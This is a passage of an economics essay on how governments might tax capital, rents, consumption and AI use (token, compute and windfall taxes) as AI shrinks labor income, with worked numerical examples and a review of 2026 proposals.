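Chamley and Judd's zero tax rate corresponds to an infinite e, because savers in their models withdraw capital without limit when the after-tax return falls below what they require. Saez and Stantcheva get a finite e by assuming that people also value wealth for its own sake, such as for security or status, and so keep some even when the return is low. Their basic model also ignores the effect of capital on wages, which is a serious omission today but would matter little in an economy without labor.

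When output is proportional to capital, e has no fixed value, because a capital tax reduces saving and so slows growth permanently. In an economy that needs workers, the tax lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. With a capital share of one third, a 30 percent tax leaves output about 16 percent lower in the long run. Suppose instead that output is proportional to capital, capital earns 10 percent, savers require 4 percent, and wealth grows by the difference. The same tax then cuts growth from 6 percent to 3 percent. After 40 years the taxed economy is 68 percent smaller than the untaxed one, and the gap keeps widening.

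The best tax rate therefore depends on how far ahead the government looks. With g at 0.2 and the same 10 percent return, the formula gives a rate of 80 percent if the government looks 10 years ahead, 20 percent if it looks 40 years ahead and 8 percent if it looks 100 years ahead. A return of 20 percent would halve these rates. The figures are rough because the formula is meant for economies that settle down, and the rates would be higher if savers were less willing to postpone spending. Still, they suggest that a permanent rate of 60 percent would be hard to defend in an economy growing this way unless people living now count for much more than their descendants.

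### The argument for steep capital taxes

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, support capital taxes even though they accept that these would slow growth. They begin with Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality grows because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Workers could use only so many tools, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited the growth of inequality. They argue that this limit would disappear if robots could work without people.

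The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. US income inequality would probably keep rising after that, because the people who save the most and earn the highest returns would pull further ahead every year. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on its income, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their capital.

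Economists replied within days. In *Taxation in a strong AI world* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen quotes the economist Tom Holden, who argues that capital taxes become less desirable as the labor share falls because they then start to reduce growth as well as the level of output. Cowen would rather tax well-located homes, luxuries and health care, and doubts that capital will come close to fully replacing labor anytime soon.

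Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the labor share would fall to zero only in a knife-edge case. Capital can outgrow wages forever only if each new machine earns more than the return savers require plus the value machines lose each year. If AI hardware loses 30 percent a year to obsolescence and savers want 3 percent, every new machine must earn over 33 percent, however many already exist. If returns ever fall below that, accumulation stops, with the capital share at perhaps 70 or 80 percent. A capital tax, even a worldwide one, could then still lower wages, because savers can respond by saving less. Albrecht adds that Trammell and Patel need capital that multiplies and moves easily to get extreme inequality, and that these features also make capital hard to tax.

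This is a strong objection to taxing capital heavily during the transition, at least while production still needs both people and machines. The model in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* supports it. Workers in the model do best with capital taxes above labor taxes in the long run, to pay for a partial basic income, but with lower capital taxes while automation is under way. This timing benefits them only slightly, by the equivalent of 0.7 percent more consumption. The objection loses force once no wages are left, as in Trammell and Patel's argument, because workers can't bear the tax through their pay. Only Holden's point about growth then remains.

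Trammell and Patel conceded part of that point in January 2026. They now say that a flat consumption tax paid back in equal amounts distorts nothing in an economy where output is proportional to capital. For people who own no capital, the comparison that matters is between this tax and a tax on capital income. Receiving 30 percent of capital income in a slower-growing economy is far better for them than receiving nothing, but it isn't obviously better than a consumption tax that raises similar sums without slowing growth.

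Trammell and Patel don't concede that equal consumption would be enough. Under a flat consumption tax, a few owners could still end up with all the capital, and Trammell and Patel fear that political power would go with it. They also doubt that governments could commit to a progressive consumption tax for long enough, since the rich could wait and spend when rates are low. The dispute is therefore partly about the purpose of the tax. Someone who cares only about living standards has little reason to tax the normal return until the consumption tax reaches its limit, while anyone who fears concentrated ownership has a reason to tax it sooner and must decide how much growth to give up.

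Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, suggests that most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits because doing so makes the economic system look legitimate. Weinzierl thinks that some discouraged investment would be a minor concern in a world of abundance. This view is plausible for a country that is already rich, but less so for one where slower growth would delay an escape from poverty.

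In a September 2026 survey of proposals, Growiec and colleagues favor capital taxes that fund a universal basic income (UBI), or universal basic capital, over consumption taxes. In their framework, a flat capital tax whose revenue is paid out equally narrows income gaps in proportion to the rate. A 50 percent tax would lower a Gini coefficient of 0.75 to about 0.38, slightly below today's US figure before redistribution. A 100 percent consumption tax, which also takes half of what people spend, narrows income gaps by only a third if people save half their income.

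That ranking deserves some caution because the survey deliberately leaves preferences unspecified, so its capital tax doesn't reduce saving, which is the whole case against such a tax. The survey also measures gaps in disposable income, including income that owners reinvest. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the same consumption tax halves the gap in consumption. The survey does confirm the worry that neither tax changes who owns the capital when everyone saves at the same rate. Trammell and Patel's tax would change ownership only because it is progressive.

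### Taxing the income or taxing the wealth

A government can tax the income from capital or its value. The choice matters because returns differ between people and may rise a great deal with AI. If everyone earned the same return, the choice would hardly matter. For example, a 2 percent tax on wealth that earns 5 percent raises as much as a 40 percent tax on the income.

| Owner's yearly return | 2% wealth tax, as a share of the return | 30% income tax, as a share of the wealth |
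|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |

A wealth tax is hardest on people whose capital earns little, which has the advantage of pushing assets toward owners who use them better. But a 2 percent wealth tax takes a tenth of the return from a monopolist earning 20 percent and all of it from a cautious saver earning 2 percent. An income tax takes the same share from both, so it collects more from unusually high returns, which are more likely to include economic rent.

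Owners can often postpone income taxes, because most countries tax the rise in a share's value only when the owner sells. In the earlier example of $1,000 invested at 20 percent, a 30 percent tax charged once, at a sale after 40 years, reduces the proceeds by 30 percent, compared with 87 percent when the return is taxed every year. Postponement therefore discourages saving less than the theorems imply, but it also lets founders who never sell and companies that never pay dividends go for decades without paying much tax. A yearly wealth tax would prevent this, but it requires valuing every asset every year, and Trammell and Patel point out that young AI companies are hard for outsiders to value because so much of their worth is secret technology.

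Steep rates make either tax harder to run. Bastani and Waldenström note that governments usually tax capital at flat rates because owners can exploit differences in rates and officials struggle to verify who the real saver is. A wealthy family facing a top rate of 60 percent has a strong incentive to spread its shares among relatives and companies.

Wealth tax rates would also have to keep up with returns. A 2 percent tax takes 40 percent of a 5 percent return but only 10 percent of a 20 percent return. Similarly, Trammell and Patel expect the American rule that foundations must spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year to have very little effect once returns are many times higher than that. They suggest raising this minimum and extending it to rich individuals, so that anyone who saved too much would have to spend the excess or lose it. They recognize that this is a 100 percent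 tax on saving above a threshold.

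## Taxing profits above the ordinary return

Taxing the ordinary return to capital discourages saving. A tax on economic rent, the profit above that return, doesn't discourage investors because they would have gone ahead without the rent. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favor taxing rents heavily wherever officials can identify them. However, a company's accounts combine the ordinary return and the rent in one profit figure.

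### How to tax only the rent

A cash-flow tax falls only on profits above the normal return, and no one has to estimate that return. The company deducts the full cost of an investment immediately, then pays tax on everything the investment brings in.

Suppose the tax rate is 50 percent, investors require 10 percent a year, and a company spends $100 on a machine. The deduction cuts its tax bill by $50, so the government has in effect paid for half the machine. A year later it takes half the proceeds. The table shows that later payment at its present value, which is its worth today when discounted at 10 percent a year.

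| Proceeds after one year | Government pays now | Government collects later | Present value of that | Government's gain | Company's return on its own $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105 | $50 | $52.50 | $47.73 | −$2.27 | 5% |
| $110 | $50 | $55 | $50 | $0 | 10% |
| $150 | $50 | $75 | $68.18 | $18.18 | 50% |

The machine that earns exactly 10 percent yields the government nothing. The machine that returns $150 earns a rent worth $36.36 today, and the government gets half of it. In every row, the company earns the same return on its own money as it would without the tax, so the tax changes no investment decision. Under an ordinary profit tax, the company deducts the $100 only as the machine wears out. It would then pay $5 in tax on the $10 profit from the machine that returns $110, earn 5 percent, and not buy it.

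The government could also avoid paying up front by exempting a set return each year. With a 10 percent allowance, the $150 machine has $40 of taxable profit, and the owner owes $20 in tax after one year, which is again worth $18.18 today. But officials have to choose the allowance. If investors need a 25 percent return because the project is risky, a 10 percent allowance leaves part of the normal return taxed.

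Both designs depend on how the government treats losses. Suppose a $100 research project returns $220 half the time and nothing the other half, an average equal to the required $110. Under the cash-flow tax, the company puts in $50 and gets back $55 on average. Now suppose the government pays no refunds and only lets the company deduct the $100 from later profit. After a success, the company pays $60 in tax and keeps $160. After a failure, it gets nothing and has no profit to deduct the $100 from. The average is $80, less than the required $110, so the company won't start the project.

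Without refunds, the tax also favors big companies, which can deduct a failed project's losses from their other profits. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, October 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, so they can't use their deductions yet, whereas Alphabet and Microsoft can. But refunds would be expensive at first. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, according to *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI. At a 50 percent rate, the government would pay $19 billion of that before the center earned anything, although it would recover some from the companies that sold the equipment. Refunds also reward anyone who can pass off personal spending as a business cost, and the reward grows with the tax rate.

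The company must not deduct interest as well. Nobody should buy the machine that returns only $105 when money costs 10 percent. But if the company borrows its $50 share, it owes $55 a year later, keeps $52.50 of the proceeds, and saves another $2.50 by deducting the $5 of interest. It therefore breaks even on a 5 percent return, half of what the project would need without the extra deduction. Korinek and Lockwood point out that the US corporate tax can already become a subsidy this way when firms deduct equipment quickly and also deduct the interest on the loan. Since the 2025 law made the equipment deduction immediate, removing the interest deduction would bring the American system fairly close to a cash-flow tax, apart from its treatment of losses.

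### When officials can't separate rent from the normal return

Korinek and Lockwood work out the theory for fixed factors, things that nobody can make more of. In their model output is

Y = A × K^γ × F^(1−γ)

where K is capital that people can build more of and F is the fixed factor, such as land. If γ is 0.8, owners of the fixed factor receive $20 of every $100 produced. A consumption tax already reaches that income when the owners spend it. In fact, a 100 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a permanent 50 percent tax on fixed-factor income plus a one-time 50 percent tax on existing capital. A government that could raise its consumption tax without limit would therefore not need a separate tax on land.

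Once the consumption tax reaches its limit, the best tax on the fixed factor is the one that satisfies

Cov(u′(c), f) = 0

Here u′(c) is a person's benefit from another dollar of spending, and f is the amount of the fixed factor the person owns. People who own more land usually benefit less from an extra dollar, so this covariance is negative. The government raises the tax until the covariance is zero. Unlike the formulas for taxing ordinary capital, this one contains no elasticity, because the amount of land is fixed.

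If officials can't tell the two kinds of income apart and have to tax both at one rate, Korinek and Lockwood show that the rate should be higher than it would be for ordinary capital alone. The Saez-Stantcheva formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the increase. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a dollar in owners' hands valued at 20 cents, the rate for ordinary capital alone was 61.5 percent. If 30 percent of capital income is rent that doesn't respond to the tax, the elasticity of the whole base falls to 0.35 and the rate rises to 70 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the rate rises from 29 to 36 percent. These increases are probably too large for AI because some rent would respond to the tax. For example, land beside a data center earns less if the tax reduces the number of data centers built.

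The single rate is a compromise that discourages more saving than two separate rates would. The resulting loss is small today because capital as a whole earns only about a third of output, but it would be far larger if capital earned nearly all of it.

### Where AI rents might be

**Land and energy sites.** Land suits this kind of tax well because its supply is nearly fixed, and Growiec and colleagues note that data centers and factories need it. But land is a small part of the cost of AI so far. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60 percent of the lifetime cost of a one-gigawatt data center, and land shares the rest with buildings, power equipment and electricity. A site with a grid connection can earn a large rent while connections are scarce. Electricity supply, however, can grow because companies can build more power plants. Growiec and colleagues favor energy taxes because meters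 make electricity use easy to measure, but a tax per kilowatt-hour, unlike a tax on the value of the site, raises the cost of running every additional server.

**Spectrum, orbits and minerals.** Korinek and Lockwood list radio spectrum, satellite slots and rare-earth deposits as possible fixed factors. Governments can charge for spectrum by auctioning licenses. Rare-earth deposits are a misleading example, because exploration can increase the known supply.

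A dataset that nobody can recreate, such as decades of one hospital system's records, earns a rent for whoever controls access to it. Taxing that rent doesn't reduce the amount of data that already exists, but it discourages companies from collecting similar data in the future.

**Chips.** NVIDIA, a chip designer, has the largest visible profits in AI. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026. Its operating income, after research expenses, was $77.5 billion, or 67 cents per dollar of sales. Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on such profits separately from a tax on chip owners, since only the designer's profits are likely to contain large rents.

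**AI models.** The developers of the leading models have few close competitors, but so far they haven't made profits like NVIDIA's. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charges for a donation program, was 15 percent, down from 19 percent a quarter earlier.

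*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a model of the United Kingdom, nonetheless attributes the lasting surplus to the intellectual property behind AI models. A corporate tax would miss most of it, because British firms that use the models would deduct the license fees and the profit would show up abroad. The paper therefore recommends a levy on AI revenue, which is easier to collect but applies whether or not the company earns any rent. At 3 percent, it would have cost Anthropic about $510 million in the third quarter, nearly doubling its operating loss.

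### Profits that repay a gamble

A developer's profit can be the return on a risky investment even when it looks like pure rent. Economists call such profit a quasi-rent. The developer would keep selling an existing model for far less, but nobody would have built the model without the prospect of the profit.

Suppose five labs each spend $10 billion trying to build a breakthrough model, and one succeeds and earns $60 billion. The winner's profit is $50 billion, so a 50 percent tax on windfall profits would collect $25 billion. But the five labs together spent $50 billion to earn $60 billion, so the tax turns their combined profit of $10 billion into a loss of $15 billion. A lab considering the next attempt can expect to get back only $7 billion for its $10 billion, and won't try. If the government had instead refunded half of each lab's spending at the start and taken half of the $60 billion,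 each lab would have put in $5 billion and gotten back $6 billion on average, the same 20 percent gain as without a tax.

Governments will still be tempted to tax the winner's profits, because the tax can't undo a model that already exists, but it is hard to present as a one-time surprise when the industry is always working on the next model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Nolan reported that it has also committed to about $895 billion of spending, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Any large profits it earns around 2030 will first have to cover this spending.

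The government can still tax developers' profits, but it should announce the tax before companies invest, share their losses, and let companies already in the market deduct past spending with interest. Discouraging some research might also do little harm if several labs were racing to discover the same thing. But no one can observe how much return a developer needs to justify the risk, and Korinek and Lockwood see this as a basic difficulty in telling rent from the reward for risk.

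### Will the rents last?

The first reason to expect large rents in AI is scale. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can afford it, and Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that economies of scale and scope push the AI market toward concentration. NVIDIA's figures are the best evidence that such rents already exist. Its revenue doubled in the year to the latest quarter, and its gross margin still rose slightly, to 74.8 percent. Competitors have had plenty of reason to undercut it but haven't yet managed to.

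Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. A score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, and under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls 75-fold a year just after a new level of performance appears, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium only briefly before competition and better technology bring the price down.

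Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. The best ones that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Tabarrok (2026) thinks this threat is smaller than it looks because the leading companies' own models are also getting cheaper at each level of performance (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

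Falling prices don't show that rents are disappearing, however, because costs are falling too. A company whose price and cost both drop 13-fold keeps the same margin. Customers may not be spending less either. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality and found that they fell by about half each year, far more slowly than Epoch AI estimated. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use many more tokens for each task.

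Profit margins are better evidence, and they suggest that the rents are currently in chips and scarce computing capacity. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and the company attributed its loss mainly to expensive short-term computing. The rents could quickly shift to a developer if chip supply catches up while that developer pulls ahead of its rivals. A cash-flow tax on every company would still collect them, but a tax on chip makers alone would not.

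The revenue would be modest at first. A 50 percent tax on NVIDIA's operating income at the latest quarter's rate would raise about $155 billion a year, or half a percent of US GDP. That includes the corporate tax NVIDIA already pays. Brookings estimates that rents make up at least 60 percent of the US corporate tax base, so taxing those rents at 50 percent instead of 21 would add roughly $370 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of GDP. By comparison, OECD governments collect about 14.6 percent of GDP from wages. In an economy where capital earned 90 percent of output and a fifth of that was rent, the same 50 percent rate would raise 9 percent of output.

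Governments also shouldn't protect a monopoly in order to tax it. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist raises the price of AI, which slows adoption and leaves less total income to share. Competition would lower the price but also remove the tax revenue from monopoly profits.

### Windfall taxes, past and proposed

The best-known American windfall tax was badly designed. In 1980 Congress taxed the difference between the selling price of domestic oil and a fixed base price, whatever the oil had cost to produce. This discouraged drilling because the tax fell on output rather than rent. The Congressional Research Service later estimated that it reduced domestic production by 1 to 8 percent. Officials had forecast that the tax would raise $393 billion by 1990. But oil prices fell, and it had raised about $80 billion when Congress repealed it in 1988, or roughly half that after subtracting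 lost income tax revenue.

Britain did better in 1997 with a one-time tax on privatized utilities. The government multiplied each company's average profit in its first years after privatization by nine, subtracted the price the state had sold it for, and taxed the difference at 23 percent. The tax raised £5.2 billion. It depended only on past profits and sale prices, so no company could reduce its bill by investing less.

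The US excess profits tax of the Second World War exempted profits up to a company's prewar average or a set return on its capital, and took as much as 95 percent of the rest. At that rate, an extra dollar of costs reduced after-tax profit by only 5 cents, so managers had little reason to avoid waste.

Several current American proposals would tax activity rather than rent. Ramzanali's options include a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips, as well as a windfall profits tax. A charge on each chip would come out of the chip maker's profit only while chips are scarce, and after that it would raise the cost of computing. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed an excise tax on data centers, which has the same drawback. Senator Mark Kelly's bill targets profits. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes it as an attempt to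 use tech profits to address job losses. Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the fund would pay for infrastructure and environmental repair.

In the Tax Policy Center commentary *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel agree that a tax on a true windfall would leave the underlying investment intact. But they doubt that the present tax system could capture much of such a windfall, and think any substantial revenue may be years away.

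*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposed that AI developers sign a promise to share any extreme profits they later earn. This requires persuading a few firms instead of a legislature, and the money could go to people in any country. Like a tax announced in advance, the promise lets investors know the terms before they commit their money. However, it binds only the firms that sign, and the clause could excuse them from paying if the combined cost of the clause and taxes became too high.

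## Taxing consumption, including the use of AI

Taxing American corporate rents at 50 percent would raise revenue by only a little over 1 percent of GDP, so a government losing its wage taxes would need a much larger source. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to fill the gap as long as people consume most of what the economy produces. About 170 countries already have a VAT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Politicians and AI executives have also proposed separate taxes on AI use, and the case for those depends on how an ordinary consumption tax works.

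### A wage tax and a levy on wealth in one

A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a wage tax combined with a one-time levy on the wealth people own when the tax begins. If the consumption tax adds a fraction τ to prices, the equivalent rate on both wages and existing wealth is

τ / (1+τ)

so a 50 percent consumption tax takes a third of each.

Under that tax, a worker who earns $60,000 and spends all of it gets $40,000 of goods and pays $20,000 of tax. A wage tax of one third would also leave the worker $40,000 to spend. Someone with $900,000 in the bank when the tax starts can buy only $600,000 of goods, as if the government had taken a third of the account.

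Neither version discourages saving. Suppose the worker saves $1,000 of pay for 40 years at 5 percent. It grows to $7,040, which buys $4,693 of goods after the consumption tax. Under the wage tax, the worker has $667 to save, which also grows to $4,693. In both cases, waiting 40 years multiplies what the worker can buy by 7.04, as it would with no tax.

The wage tax, however, brings in $333 immediately, while the consumption tax brings in $2,347 forty years later. The two are worth the same only if the government invests the $333 at 5 percent, and Korinek and Lockwood assume this in their proof.

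The proof also requires a constant tax rate. Expecting the rate to rise from 50 to 100 percent would discourage saving much as a capital tax would, because every dollar not spent before the increase would lose a quarter of its buying power.

### Why the rate has no ceiling when nobody works

Without wages, a consumption tax is only a levy on existing wealth. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, this levy doesn't discourage any activity, so the government has no reason to stop raising it. For example, two households might have $900,000 and $100,000 of capital, and each would spend 5 percent of its wealth a year if there were no tax. The government pays out the revenue in equal shares.

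| Consumption tax rate | Equivalent levy on wealth | Richer household's yearly consumption | Poorer household's yearly consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| 50% | 33% | $38,333 | $11,667 |
| 100% | 50% | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| 900% | 90% | $27,000 | $23,000 |
| 9,900% | 99% | $25,200 | $24,800 |

In every row, total consumption is $50,000 and the capital grows at the same pace. The households' consumption approaches equality as the tax rate rises toward infinity.

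Something similar can happen while people still work, if most inequality comes from inherited wealth. The government would then want a very high consumption tax, along with a wage subsidy to keep work worthwhile. With a 200 percent consumption tax, it would have to match every dollar of pay with another dollar to hold the total wedge on work at one third. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a guide to the direction of reform, since nobody could run such a system.

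The table also shows how an equal payment makes a flat tax progressive. At 50 percent, the richer household pays $19,167 in tax and the poorer one $5,833. Each gets $12,500 back, so the poorer household gains $6,667. Measured against yearly income, the tax looks much less progressive, because rich people save more. Someone who earns $1 million and spends $150,000, tax included, owes $37,500 after subtracting the payment, or less than 4 percent of income. Someone who earns and spends $60,000 owes $7,500, or 12.5 percent. The rich saver pays the rest only when they spend their savings.

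### What holds the rate down

Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax replacing every other American tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent if it covered all consumption, since taxes take a quarter of GDP and consumption is about two thirds of GDP. If a third of consumption went untaxed, the rate would have to be 56 percent. If all consumption were taxed but capital owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to a third of output, the rate would have to be 75 percent. The tax would never reach wealth that nobody spends.

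Higher rates increase the gain from evasion. A plumber and a customer who settle a $200 job in cash can share $20 in saved tax at a 10 percent rate and $200 at a 100 percent rate. A VAT gives business customers a reason to ask for an invoice, because they need it to reclaim the tax, but it gives households none. The harm from a tax also grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 60 percent tax does about nine times as much harm as a 20 percent tax.

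People can also avoid the tax by doing things for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of a dishwasher, which the tax makes more expensive, while the time spent washing dishes by hand stays untaxed. This will probably limit the tax more as jobs disappear, because people without jobs have more time to cook, repair and barter.

For a small country, cross-border shopping is a nuisance, but the bigger risk is that owners of capital move abroad. Under a 100 percent consumption tax, someone with $10 million can buy only $5 million of goods at home. They could buy $10 million of goods by moving to a country without the tax, and they could do so without moving their factories or data centers.

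The one-time levy is also hard on retirees. A couple with $300,000 saved from taxed wages can buy only $200,000 of goods after a 50 percent consumption tax arrives. Younger workers might get a wage tax cut in return, but that doesn't help someone who has stopped working. An equal payment of $12,500 a year would make up the couple's loss in eight years. Korinek and Lockwood think the switch would be less disruptive than it sounds, partly because many countries let people save for retirement untaxed and tax the withdrawals, which works much like a consumption tax. Retirees with such savings would need a cut in the tax on withdrawals to avoid paying twice.

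Governments may also be tempted to repeat the levy by raising the consumption tax rate. An increase from 50 to 100 percent cuts what existing savings can buy by another quarter. An open levy on wealth creates the same temptation, which is one reason economists rarely recommend one. A consumption tax only makes the levy less visible. This problem does not arise in the model because it assumes the tax rate stays constant forever.

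### When different goods deserve different rates

The standard advice is to tax most goods at the same rate. This rests partly on Atkinson and Stiglitz's result, and partly on the argument that taxes discourage work, which keeps overall rates too low for other distortions to matter much. Korinek and Lockwood expect both reasons to weaken as labor income shrinks. Rates could then be much higher, and evasion and home production would cause most of the distortion.

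A government can reduce that damage by varying its rates. If officials can't catch cash payments to boat crews, they can tax boats and moorings more heavily. If a uniform tax pushes people to wash dishes by hand, they can tax dishwashers less, or soap and sponges more. The economist Frank Ramsey set out this approach in 1927, and rich countries have mostly ignored it since. The gains would be tiny at a 10 percent rate and could be large at 60 percent. Korinek and Lockwood concede that nobody yet knows which distortions will matter most, so a government writing detailed rate schedules now would be guessing. Every special rate would also give some industry a reason to lobby for its own.

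### Which AI taxes are really consumption taxes

Most proposed taxes on AI turn out to be familiar taxes on either consumption or capital. The table follows Korinek and Lockwood's classification.

| Tax | What it falls on | Nearest ordinary tax | Their advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Text, images and other AI output | Consumption tax, if only final users pay | Charge through a VAT, exempting businesses |
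| Digital services tax | Subscriptions and online transactions | Consumption tax, if only final users pay | Fold into the existing VAT |
| Robot services tax | Robot cleaning, care or entertainment sold to households | Consumption tax | Charge when the household buys the service |
| Compute tax | Chips and computing power | Capital tax | Save mainly for an economy where AI uses much of the output |
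| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Capital tax | The same |

The advice rests on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that, under broad conditions, a government should not tax the inputs businesses use to make other things and should instead tax people on what they end up with. Breaking this rule makes production inefficient, meaning the economy could produce more by rearranging its inputs. Suppose AI can draft a contract for $100 and a person can do it for $105. A 10 percent tax on AI raises its price to $110, so a law firm hires the person. Drafting the contract then uses $5 more in resources, assuming the person had other useful work to do, and the government collects nothing from the tax.

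Lockwood accepts taxes on final use of AI but not on AI that companies use in production. An example of taxable final use, which TaxProf Blog reprinted from the New York Times, is someone using ChatGPT to write a love letter. The Cato Institute (2026) likewise objects that compute taxes raise costs before anyone has produced a final good. A compute tax also requires officials to decide which computing counts as AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce search results should count if those results later help train a model.

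### How a tax on business use piles up

A VAT can collect money from businesses without taxing production, because each business reclaims the tax it paid to its suppliers. A tax on every sale has no such refund. Suppose three businesses in a supply chain all sell AI services. A model developer sells $100 of tokens to a software company, which adds $100 of its own work and sells a legal assistant to an AI-run law firm. The law firm adds another $100 and sells the finished service to a family.

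| Sale | Price with a 10% VAT | Tax remitted | Price with a 10% tax on every sale | Tax remitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to software company | $110 | $10 | $110 | $10 |
| Software company to law firm | $220 | $10 | $231 | $21 |
| Law firm to family | $330 | $10 | $364.10 | $33.10 |
| Total tax | | $30 | | $64.10 |

Under the VAT, the software company collects $20 from the law firm, reclaims the $10 it paid the developer, and sends the government the difference. Under the tax on every sale, it can't reclaim the $10, so it includes that in its price and pays tax on it too. The family pays an effective tax rate of 21 percent instead of 10. A single company that did all three jobs would owe $30 under either system, so under the tax on every sale it could undercut the separate companies by $34.10. That tax therefore encourages mergers in an industry that already tends toward concentration.

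In their Brookings summary, Korinek and Lockwood therefore want a token tax charged at retail, with sales between businesses exempt. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, fairly describes this as a sales tax or VAT on consumer AI services. In a country whose VAT already covers chatbot subscriptions, an extra token tax makes sense only if there is reason to tax AI more than films or restaurant meals. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that it would be better to extend the VAT to digital services it currently misses. Lockwood was open to a token tax. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues for keeping tax policy flexible instead of basing it on one forecast of AI's future.

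A tax on AI confined to final users wouldn't raise much yet. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. A 10 percent tax on all of it would raise $6.8 billion, about 0.1 percent of what the federal government collects. A tax on final users alone would raise less, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses.

### What counts as a token

Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who wants a token tax partly to slow layoffs, argued in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. But each company decides how its software splits text into tokens, so the same sentence can have a different number of tokens in different models, and the number can also vary by language. If the tax were a fixed amount per token, a company could halve its tax by making each token twice as long. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president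 of the American Action Forum, said in the Bloomberg article that he doubted anyone could define a token precisely.

Falling prices are a bigger problem for a fixed fee. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens and the fee is 10 cents, so the tax is 10 percent. If prices halve every year, as Zhu estimated after adjusting for quality, the same fee becomes a 20 percent tax after one year and an 80 percent tax after three. If prices instead fall 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, the fee exceeds the price within a year.

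It is easy to get the size of a fee on AI use wrong. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they process, but didn't say what fraction. If a unit is a token, even a hundredth of a cent comes to $100 per million tokens, a hundred times the price in the example. Steyer's campaign also said the tax would apply to large corporate use and not to consumers, the reverse of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

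A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems, since neither the length of a token nor its price changes the rate. Companies could still shift revenue away from AI. If an office software subscription costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, someone has to decide how much of the $30 is for AI. A company that uses its own model internally makes no sale to tax.

### The 2026 token-tax bill

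The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Casar and two Democratic colleagues introduced in the House on August 6, 2026, would tax the use of AI tokens and create a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a company would owe 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, whichever is more. The rates would rise once unemployment passes 5 percent. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, has said the company would pay a 10 percent token tax.

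In a New York Times interview that appears in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, Casar said that taxing the higher of two bases stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. In practice, the tax would usually be based on revenue. A company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe $300 million, and it would owe more under the token base only if its tokens were worth over $15 billion. That could happen to a company that offers a lot of free use or runs its own models on a large scale, but officials would have to estimate what those tokens would have sold for.

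PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, adds that the tax would start a year after the bill became law and would exclude some research and nonprofit uses. All the money would go into a trust fund for grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits, with up to a fifth available for training. The grants would create jobs of at least 30 hours a week, with health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, in fields such as child care and housing. At 3 percent, Anthropic would owe about $2 billion a year on its current revenue, enough to fund 34,000 jobs that cost $60,000 each.

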